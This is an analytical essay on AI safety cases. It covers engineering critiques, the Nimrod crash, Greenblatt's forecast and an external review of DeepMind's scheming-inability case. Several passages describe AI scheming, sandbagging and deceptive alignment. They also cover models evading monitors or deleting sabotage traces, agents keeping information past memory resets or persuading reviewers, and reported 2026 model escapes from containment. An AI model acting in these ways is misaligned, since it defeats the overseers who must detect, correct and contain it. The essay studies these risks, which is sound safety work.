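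Sketching a safety case forces the writer to assume the results of experiments that nobody has run. Suppose the writer wants to argue that people can supervise a model more capable than themselves by using other AI systems as assistants. The argument depends on the assistants remaining helpful when the model surpasses its supervisors, but existing experiments only approximate that situation. The writer can mark the claim as unsupported, so that researchers know which result the safety case still needs.

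Clymer and colleagues rated individual safety arguments on whether developers could use them soon, the most confidence they could provide, and whether they would still apply to very powerful systems. No argument received full marks on all three. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list more basic unsolved problems, including how to word the top claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, and whether future models could deliberately underperform on tests. They hope writing more safety case sketches will help solve many of them.

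The claim that safety cases are useful even when they fail is hard to refute, because supporters can credit a successful case with showing that the system is safe and a failed one with revealing a gap. To make the claim testable, they would have to base a prediction on it that could turn out false.

If safety case sketches guide research, they should reveal gaps that researchers would otherwise have missed or underrated. Many of the problems they list fail that test, since researchers were already studying sandbagging and the supervision of stronger models for other reasons. It would count against the claim if specialists who spent a week listing open problems produced as good a list as specialists who spent the week on a sketch. The lists should also change which projects funders and laboratories choose.

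In its post, AISI also predicts that many lessons will carry over even if the details of safety methods change. Researchers can check this by comparing the 2024 sketches with developers' safety cases for later models. If the later cases depend on claims that are missing from the sketches, starting early was of little benefit.

Even a safety case that guides research very well does not protect the public if a company releases the model despite gaps in the evidence. The burden-of-proof argument implies that some safety cases will fail and stop releases or training runs. If a company wrote dozens of safety cases for increasingly dangerous models and none delayed a decision, the most likely explanation would be that it had never really borne the burden of proof.

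## The view that AI has borrowed the argument without the engineering

Some of the most detailed criticism of AI safety cases comes from safety engineers who want AI developers to use them. They think developers have adopted the written argument but left out most of the engineering that makes it worth reading.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York list 13 papers and company policies on AI safety cases. Much of this work cites older industries as a precedent. They argue that the precedent counts only if AI developers also adopt the techniques those industries use. Otherwise, they say, developers should find another name for presenting safety evidence at release.

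This objection applies to developers who cite nuclear power as a precedent, but not to the burden-of-proof argument, which would hold even if no other industry had written a safety case.

### What the engineers find missing

Safety depends on where a system operates as well as on how it works. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Most frontier AI safety cases concern a general-purpose model before anyone knows what it will be part of. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object that such a model cannot cause harm on its own. For example, the danger that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon also depends on the novice's intentions and access to materials, which no test of the model measures.

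Their paper includes an example of the traditional approach, a satellite that uses a neural network to look for wildfires and alert the emergency services. The engineers identified two hazards. The services might miss a real fire, or they might go to one that does not exist. The engineers derived three safety requirements from the first hazard. The system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and detect 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images of the area. They derived a limit on false alarms from the second hazard, set at the rate of an existing service, which averaged 52 a month. The developers and testers then know what the network has to achieve and what counts as a failure.

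Teams testing frontier models tend to do the reverse, measuring a capability and then debating whether the score is worrying. Feakins and colleagues consider setting derived requirements one of the hardest problems for AI safety cases, because the industry has no settled standards to derive them from.

Developers also lack a systematic way of finding hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no structured method. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its systems failed to meet their safety requirements, and they trace the failures that did occur to requirements that were wrong or incomplete. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty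 sensor. If AI is similar, better tests for the dangers a company has identified will do little about the ones it has missed. However, the aviation record is evidence for careful engineering and provides little evidence for safety cases, since aviation mostly certifies software without an explicit safety argument.

An acceptable level of risk is harder to set. British operators must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for AI, partly because without it, even a negligible chance of a catastrophe of unlimited severity would be unacceptable. But if the possible harm is human extinction, almost no safeguard is grossly too expensive, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and a company's safety team cannot settle that alone. Bloomfield and Rushby regard it as a social and political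 decision that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

The engineers also want evidence about how the developer built the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it stayed in the air during tests. AI safety cases mostly rely on testers having found nothing dangerous in the finished model.

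*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how little such testing can prove. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a number of hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. This assumes that every possible failure rate was equally likely at the start. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion hours. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support that figure, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Aviation reaches that rate by combining tests with a detailed understanding of the design.

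For an AI model, evidence about development could include how the company filtered the training data, whether managers considered the risks of a new architecture before building it, and the company's safety culture. Feakins and colleagues read the 2025 AISI paper by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about culture matter only for weak systems. They think the opposite is more plausible, because more depends on the judgement of the people around a model when it is powerful and opaque.

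Finally, they complain that developers treat the safety case as a document for release day and do not maintain it throughout the model's life. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines narrowed this gap, at least in written policy, by extending the idea to training.

### A worked example

Feakins and colleagues drew a safety case in GSN to show what they had in mind. Their top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated setting, such as a public service or part of a transport network. Below it is a list of hazardous events, with a marker where the developer must justify its confidence that the list is complete. The example develops two of them:

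- **CBRN capabilities:** the model gives users dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information.
- **Deceptive alignment:** the model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

For each event, the developer has to argue that its controls were sufficient during development, at deployment and afterwards. For CBRN, the developer first removes dangerous material from the training data. It then trains the model further to make it less likely to reveal any dangerous knowledge it still learned, uses written rules to help it resist jailbreaks, checks identities to limit who can use it, and monitors for harmful output. Against deceptive alignment, the developer trains the model to report its reasoning more faithfully, examines its internal workings for signs that it can detect when it is being tested, and monitors it with another model.

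This is an improvement on a safety case that consists of capability scores. A reviewer can see which controls apply at each stage and ask what remains if the data filter fails. But all the results in the example are placeholders, and several are only relative improvements, such as an "X%" fall in harmful output compared with earlier models. Suppose the earlier model gave dangerous help in one attempt out of 100, and the new controls cut that by 90%. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Without a requirement like the 95% in the wildfire example, nobody can tell whether the control is sufficient.

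The deceptive alignment branch has a more basic problem. The diagram gives two definitions and leaves the developer to choose, but engineers cannot derive a requirement from a hazard they have not yet defined. Some of the evidence also comes from the model's stated reasoning, which a deceptive model has a motive to falsify. Inspecting the model's internal workings is valuable here because it does not rely on what the model says.

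### How far experience transfers

The engineers' case for import depends partly on how closely frontier AI resembles the industries that developed these methods.

| | Older industries | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of design | An aircraft type or oil platform keeps much the same design for decades. | Each training run produces a different system, and users add tools after release. | Weakens it, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. |
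| Understanding of failure | Engineers know how most components work and how they fail. | Nobody can explain a learned model's behaviour in detail. | Weakens it for arguments that the model is sound; strengthens it for independent checks around the model. |
| Incident data | Airlines report incidents promptly, and investigators look for the causes. | Small failures are common, but companies hold most of the records. | Strengthens it for incident reporting; weakens it for numerical claims about catastrophes. |
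| Competence of the regulator | HSE's assessors could challenge a safety case and refuse it. | Government experts can test some models but generally cannot refuse a release. | Weakens it. |
| Time between versions | Usually years | Often months | Weakens it, because reviewers have less time and each version builds up less of a record. |

The regulator is probably the most important difference, because the best evidence from offshore oil concerns changes that HSE's assessors obtained.

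Short intervals between versions also undermine one of aviation's main ways of gaining confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers can start with a few aircraft, good prior knowledge of the design and modest testing. Each year of safe operation then supports a prediction about the next, when more aircraft are in service. The method assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is a poor assumption if the developer replaces the model within the first year.

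Incident reporting transfers better to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. AI developers could learn from failures the same way, and faster, because they can change a hosted model for all its users at once. But learning from a failure does not prevent an irreversible catastrophe, so for such risks Bloomfield and Rushby would use the same methods to detect near misses early.

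Even if AI safety cases perfectly matched those in older industries, that would not prove that the methods work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that those industries adopted safety cases on "face validity rather than conclusive evidence of their utility".

### An attempt to supply the hazard analysis

Mylius tested whether one established method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), could fill part of the gap. STPA treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and maps who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, wrong or badly timed, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. The analyst then works out what could cause each of these errors.

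Mylius examined a published sketch of a control safety case, in which a company uses an untrusted AI agent to help with its own research. The safeguards must stop the agent from sending secret code out of the company. Mylius mapped 14 elements, including staff, monitoring models and software, and followed one of 18 hazards through four examples of unsafe commands.

The causes varied. Commercial pressure might lead staff to delay a shutdown, and the security team might lack the authority to insist on one. A reset of the agent's memory might fail unnoticed, or the agent might find a way to keep information despite a successful reset. The agent might also persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious. A capability test would not reveal that the security team lacked authority, so this finding supports the engineers' demand for evidence about the organisation.

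Mylius's study is still weak mechanism evidence. The deployment was hypothetical, and the original sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so finding omissions was fairly easy. Nobody spent the same time looking for hazards without STPA, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same hazards. A pilot at Google is more encouraging, although it concerned the reliability of conventional services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

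Cost may decide whether developers use the method. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, not value, as the main constraint on this kind of analysis. Mylius expects language models to take over some of the work because STPA divides it into small, traceable tasks. But those tools introduce hazards too. The 2026 paper applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and identified hazards that included unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors.

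### Whether a partial safety case is better than none

Supporters of current AI safety cases can reply that full safety engineering is impossible for a system nobody can specify. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They divide the traditional process into eight steps, ending with the safety case. The first five, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements, are difficult for a general-purpose model because its uses are unknown. The next two, specifying the system and verifying it, are difficult because nobody understands in detail how the model works. That leaves only the safety case, which is roughly what AI developers have borrowed.

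Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the model as little as possible. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they recommend "safe use of AI" over "safe AI", with independent checks around the model and several layers of defence. On a drone, for example, a simple monitor can block any sudden change of direction that the AI orders. A general-purpose assistant is harder to guard, because correct behaviour is difficult to define and the monitor may itself need AI.

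A partial safety case can be enough if the model is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby draw a comparison with nuclear power, where the best answer to the fear that a civil reactor might explode like a bomb is that its core does not contain enough fissile material. This is much stronger than an estimate that such an explosion is unlikely. An inability argument likewise claims that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, and if that is true, the details of its development matter much less. In 2024, AISI considered capability tests sufficient for severe risks such as loss of control because existing models lacked the necessary abilities.

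The comparison also shows the limits of the reply. Physics rules out the nuclear explosion, but the main evidence of a model's inability comes from tests that may have missed something. Once a model is too capable for an inability argument to hold, the missing engineering matters far more.

For stronger models, the value of a partial safety case depends on whether it discloses what is missing. If it states that the hazard analysis is incomplete and that nobody has agreed on an acceptable risk, a board has good reasons to wait. GSN has a symbol for marking goals that still need support. If the document leaves out those warnings, the board may trust it because it is called a safety case, even though the work needed to justify that trust has not been done.

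### Where the two sides still differ

One dispute is over what the safety case should cover. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulation to focus on the deployed system and its application, while many AI researchers want a decision about the model before anyone builds a product with it. OpenAI's two containment failures in 2026 both happened before release, which supports the researchers' view on timing. But a training facility is also a system, with a known network, staff and isolation controls, so a developer can analyse its hazards without predicting every future use of the model.

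The two sides also disagree about which risks deserve the most attention. In October 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby thought superintelligence was remote and wanted policymakers to concentrate on failures and misuse of systems only slightly more capable than those that existed then. Within a year, the failures at OpenAI made their forecast seem less secure. Their warning about ordinary harms doesn't depend on that forecast, because a minor fault can become intolerable when millions of people use the same model.

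The engineers disagree about counter-cases. Feakins and colleagues object to the proposal that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. They note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, recommend explicit counter-cases to guard against confirmation bias.

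The deepest disagreement is over whether anyone can show that a powerful model is trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem", while Clymer and colleagues keep trustworthiness as one of their main types of argument. Both groups favour monitoring, which Clymer and colleagues rate among their top three arguments. But Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor, and nobody yet knows how to show this when the model is more capable than its monitors.

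## The view that safety cases deserve little weight

The York engineers think AI developers have left out most of the work behind a safety case. Other critics object to the task itself, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to conclude that it is. Some AI researchers add that companies won't manage to write convincing safety cases for the most dangerous models and will build those models anyway.

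### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, advised the US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster. At the time, many people were calling for the United States to adopt safety cases offshore. Leveson studied the method and argued against it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Suppose a team has to support the claim that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and in one of its 20 tests the model gives a surprisingly good answer. The team has a motive to dismiss that answer as a fluke, while a team assigned to show that the model is dangerous would see it as the most promising result to investigate.

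Leveson would give engineers the job of finding problems. *Safe by design?* (2020), a blogger's report on one of her talks, uses the heading "All we can do is find problems". This changes what people look for, but somebody still has to decide when they have looked long enough, and saying that a hard search found nothing serious is also an argument for safety.

Defenders of safety cases take confirmation bias seriously. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept the criticism as credible, though they reject the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. People still disagree about whether an explicit argument makes reviewers more biased than the same evidence would without one. One participant in a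 debate among safety engineers, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic difference, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime. That is one person's impression, and nobody in the debate had experimental evidence to counter it.

Leveson prefers fixed rules partly because she thinks they avoid the bias. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, argued that every regime is open to the bias because developers always supply the evidence. He said a company can hold the required review, file excellent paperwork and still miss the fault. Leveson answered that a company following a required process cannot choose what to tell the regulator. That does not answer his point about the review, because the company in his example had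 followed the process.

Peter Wilkinson, who worked on the British offshore regime and later helped to design Australia's, thinks regulators should counter bias by challenging every safety case. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014), he also disputes Leveson's claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases. She gave no source for it, and he found that the North Sea figures did not support it.

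Leveson doubts that most governments could staff such a regulator. By her figures, Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per rig. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Expertise is scarce too. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on the companies' probability calculations. She asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. A government reviewer who cannot explain why an AI model behaves as it does is in much the same position.

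### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969. Over the next 20 years, its manufacturers made design decisions that left 400-degree pipes in a compartment that could collect fuel and had no fire suppression system.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod, started on a safety case for the aircraft in 2001, a year before new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE did the first two phases, a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

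*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found failures at all three organisations. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these, H73, was a fire caused by the hot pipes. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which had not read the reports carefully, later rated H73 "Tolerable". Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed.

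On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which is the bias that Leveson describes. But bias explains only part of the failure. An adviser also approved reports without reading them, and Haddon-Cave blamed years of reorganisation and budget cuts at the ministry as well.

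The Nimrod crash shows that a safety case can mislead the people who rely on it, even with an independent adviser. It doesn't show whether one military safety case in five was that bad or one in a thousand, since investigators examined this one because of the crash and nobody examined a random sample of the others.

Some evidence suggests that Nimrod was not an isolated case. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases, such as consultants who had never seen the aircraft and auditors who checked only the process. He pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness said that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. These findings suggest that bad safety cases are common, but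 they too come from inquiries into disasters and still don't show what proportion of safety cases are bad.

It is also unclear whether the crew would have been safer if nobody had written a safety case. The Nimrod had flown with the dangerous design for years before BAE started work on one. Haddon-Cave thinks such documents did harm by giving people a false sense of security. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash, which is an argument for doing safety cases properly.

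He therefore recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but make them shorter, give front-line crews a major role in writing them, and rename them "risk cases" to remind people not to assume safety. (His risk case is a reformed safety case, whereas Clymer and colleagues use the term for a counter-case.) According to DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, his review led to an independent regulator for military aviation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation added an appendix on Nimrod to its guidance for inspectors. Some industries still write long safety cases. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* puts offshore safety cases at 400 to 800 pages and notes that very few of the workers they protect will ever read one.

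Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to bring the work "in-house", by which he meant taking it away from the manufacturer. His advice doesn't support an AI company writing its own safety cases, because an AI developer is usually both the manufacturer and the operator. Its staff know how the system runs, but they also have a product to sell.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a different objection in 2025. He thought companies would probably fail to make a high-assurance safety case if, within four years, one of them built AI that outperformed top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Such a case would have to show that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was very low, perhaps below 0.25%. Greenblatt put their chance of success at under 20%.

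The first obstacle is protecting the model from theft by the most capable state hackers, which Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage in time.

The second is scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence will be favourable enough for him to put the probability of scheming at around 3%. Even then, the company would need to reduce the risk another twelvefold to reach the 0.25% limit. Safeguards that stopped nine catastrophes out of ten would still leave a risk of 0.3%. He thinks there is about a 40% chance that safeguards could not achieve even this tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive.

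The model might still be safe. A developer could reasonably believe there is an 80% chance that a model isn't scheming, yet have no way to find out whether it is. A safety case needs evidence that distinguishes a scheming model from one that isn't.

Greenblatt also expected companies to go ahead without such a safety case, because a pause could last for years while competitors carried on. Contrary to the burden-of-proof argument, he does not think the more responsible companies should stop on their own, since they could use their models to reduce the risks that others create.

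His percentages are personal judgements, and a reader who thinks scheming is less likely will reach a less pessimistic conclusion. The forecast also concerns only very powerful AI, so it gives a board little reason to reject a well-supported inability argument for a weak model. If a company soon announces a high-assurance safety case for a strong model, though, the board has good reason to distrust that company.

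### Money and polish

AI companies usually write the safety cases for models they want to release. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted, and AI companies have far more money at stake than BAE had in the Nimrod contract. Leveson reported in 2014 that some American companies promoted safety cases because they hoped to escape stricter procedures. Wilkinson replies that the British offshore rules came from a public inquiry and were neither cheap nor easy to meet. That is a good reply for a regime with a strong regulator, but it does little to defend a safety case that a company writes, reviews and approves by itself.

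People can also rely on a polished document instead of understanding the system. Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry's team had "outsourced its thinking". The team needed contractors to do that, but an AI company can get a fluent safety case from a language model in an afternoon. The best available answer is the test of understanding that Barrett and colleagues propose, which is still untried.

### The forecasts after 2026

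The events of 2026 mostly fit Greenblatt's forecast, although nobody can judge whether it was right until someone builds the kind of AI it describes. In September, OpenAI still described safety cases as an aspiration. By November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced them, but it did not claim anything like 0.25%. Its own models also escaped twice in one year, which suggests that its security was far from the level Greenblatt had in mind, although containing a model is a different problem from stopping spies.

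OpenAI halted its most capable training runs in September, which shows that a leading company will sometimes stop without a government order. But the halt lasted only 11 days, and it followed an actual escape rather than the failure of a safety case. Greenblatt had predicted that companies would accept short delays for safety and refuse long ones.

Coordination looks a little better than he expected. He wrote that basically no company showed much public interest in it. OpenAI has since suggested shared safety checks to its competitors, though so far this is only a proposal.

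None of this is strong evidence against the view of safety cases' supporters, who also expected early attempts to be rough. The two sides' expectations will differ more clearly when a company has a valuable model and a safety case that its own reviewers find unconvincing.

### What sceptics would do instead

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt proposes that companies publish a risk report, which compiles the evidence on current and near-future catastrophic risk and discusses the biggest problems with the company's own practices. He expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that "this safety case was poorly done" would not alarm anyone enough to act. He also fears that staff who have to argue for safety will look less hard for signs of danger. A company could still include a safety case in the report for others to criticise.

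A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that the label would make much difference, because a company reluctant to write about extreme dangers would be reluctant under either label. But the idea has support outside AI. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and concluded that healthcare might do better to use them to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that safety is acceptable.

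The evidence that disclosure improves outcomes is no better than the evidence that safety cases do. But disclosure requires less of a company, which can report that a model broke out without having to prove that the next one won't. OpenAI disclosed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing security tests and that nobody had told them to target that company. Outsiders can use such a report without trusting the reporting company's judgement of its own safety, but they must still trust it to report its failures, which BAE did not do.

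Leveson prefers fixed requirements. She cites civil aviation and SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson answers that one organisation runs the submarines and that they come in only a few classes, whereas oil platforms differ widely in design and ownership. Like the submarines, frontier AI has few operators, but its designs change much faster. The good records may also not be due to the requirements, since careful organisations might have done well under any rules, a weakness Graydon and Holloway found in the evidence from aviation. And if Nimrod counts against safety cases, Deepwater Horizon counts against the American rules, which did not require safety cases.

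Fixed rules still suit precautions that engineers understand. A regulator can require a company to disconnect a training system from the internet, and can check that it has done so, without needing a theory of how the model thinks. A rule for measuring whether a model is scheming would be much harder to write.

Outside access has somewhat better support, because HSE's assessors found problems offshore and got operators to fix them. But they were reviewing safety cases, so their record supports outside review and safety cases together. AI companies have only begun to try outside access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The pilot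 is too new to show what the assessors catch, and access alone does not let them stop a release.

### When the author is also the judge

Two of the objections apply to AI developers today, but only because these companies judge their own safety cases. The first is that a company's commercial interest will decide the outcome. Its staff will always hope for approval, but an outside judge who gains nothing from the release doesn't share that motive. The second is Greenblatt's expectation that companies will carry on without a convincing safety case, which they can do only if nobody else has the power to stop them.

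The remaining objections still apply when an outsider judges the safety case. Bias affects which tests the authors run and report before any reviewer sees the results. Outsiders can mistake a fluent document for a sound one, just as a board can. The technical part of Greenblatt's forecast concerns what anyone, inside or outside the developer, can prove about a powerful model. The shortage of expertise gets worse with an outside judge, because the people who know the most about a model usually work for its developer.

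Having a separate organisation assess the safety case is also not enough by itself. BAE wrote most of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry, which had its own adviser, accepted it. But the ministry needed the aircraft for operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the adviser never read the reports. HSE's assessors, by contrast, had no commercial interest in oil production. They read what the operators sent them, replied with hundreds of objections, and could shut a platform down.

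## What reviews of real AI safety cases have found

HSE's issue notes show what its assessors objected to and what operators changed in response. AI now has a similar but much smaller record, because outside reviewers have published their objections to a safety case from Google DeepMind and to several risk reports from Anthropic. These reviewers had no power to refuse a release, but their work is some of the first direct evidence on whether challenging the safety argument for a real model exposes important flaws.

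### Google DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the company's safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) sets out the argument in detail.

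Phuong and colleagues first claim that a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to act against its overseers' wishes without their noticing. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people. The other is situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings, such as how its developers monitor it. They think a basic level of situational awareness would be enough.

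Phuong and colleagues then claim that the model lacks these capabilities, and rely on tests to show it. In one of the five tests of stealth, the model had to spot an opportunity for sabotage, take it and delete the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it. They compared the model's results with those of a few human volunteers. In most of the 11 tests of situational awareness, the model could complete its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file.

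If the claim that severe harm requires both capabilities was true, a model that lacked either one could not cause such harm, so the company needed only one of the two sets of tests to be convincing.

### What the reviewers found

Stephen Barrett, who also led the robotics trial described earlier, worked with a team of six. Each member spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on their draft. They praised the company for publishing the safety case and found the case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses.

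Much of the reviewers' criticism was about vagueness. They could not tell whether the safety case had supported a real decision to deploy the model or was only research. Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search.

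The safety case also left unclear what counted as the system. In practice, a company connects a model to tools, gives it a memory and puts people in charge of checking its work. The reviewers identified 11 components in such a system, and the company's tests covered only one of them, the language model. This gap affects the conclusion because the other components could make up for abilities the model lacks. A model that could not work out its own situation might not need to if an employee pasted internal documents into its instructions. The surrounding software might also split a harmful project into steps that each looked innocent, so the model would need less stealth.

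The reviewers described ways a model could cause severe harm without either capability. In one, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in an isolated environment but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and open internet access. The agent collects passwords and sends them outside. This example was hypothetical, but in July 2026 a model did escape from isolation during security tests at OpenAI.

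They also looked for real events that contradicted the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused severe harm without exceptional stealth because the usual checks failed.

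CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the claim as Phuong and colleagues worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its losses were less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both events were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to find a damaging change that its reviewers were likely to approve. That may still take much less stealth than the most skilled humans have, since CrowdStrike's staff made such a change unintentionally.

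### How much the tests supported

The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the company's claim was true than if it was false. For instance, a model that fails to edit a configuration file might lack situational awareness, but it might also be bad at using the tools or stop too soon. They rated the results as moderate support for narrow claims about the tests and weak support for claims about real use.

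| Capability | Moderate support | Weak support |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the company's tasks. | The model lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment. |
| Situational awareness | Current models do not reliably show the particular behaviours that the tests measure. | Current models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment. |

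The safety case needs the claims in the right-hand column. The tests also provided less independent evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same thing, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests were meaningful evidence for the company's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, models changed people's decisions without being detected in 35–56% of attempts.

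The team then wrote three counter-cases. In the first, on testing, they argue that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and that nobody can establish the safety of such a critical system by observing its behaviour alone. In the second, on human oversight, they point out that the company had not specified who would check the model's work or who could shut it down, and that an AI system can produce more than people can review. In the third, they argue that even excellent tests of a model are insufficient without evidence about the company that runs it. Managers might relax controls to save money, for example, or an updated model might differ from the one tested. This resembles the York engineers' complaint that AI developers provide too little evidence about how they work.

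### What the structured method added

The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby for building and examining an assurance case until no credible doubt could change its conclusion. Comparing their findings with what they would have found by simply reading the paper would help show whether the method was worth the effort.

Barrett and colleagues report something close to this comparison in an appendix. Before the structured work began, each team member read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and the members could see that the safety case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering found more problems. But the team had spent the previous week studying Assurance 2.0 and CAE, so the members already knew something about the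 method when they did this reading.

The structured work produced some findings that a quick reading probably would not, such as the count of near-identical tests. It also left out some good points. At the end of the project, the team returned to its early notes and found four significant concerns that it had not developed:

- The safety case examines whether the model can scheme, but not whether it is inclined to.
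- It treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when the ability might be partial.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The safety case is supposed to be an inability argument, but it relies on human oversight, which makes it look more like a control argument.

The last of these is a serious objection, because a developer making a control argument has to show that its oversight works, and Google DeepMind provided little evidence of that.

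The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark 10 of them as ones Google DeepMind had already noted itself, including the possibility of sandbagging and the small number of human volunteers. The company still expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, but the reviewers thought that a safety case with unresolved defeaters could not support a deployment unless somebody had assessed the remaining risk and justified accepting it.

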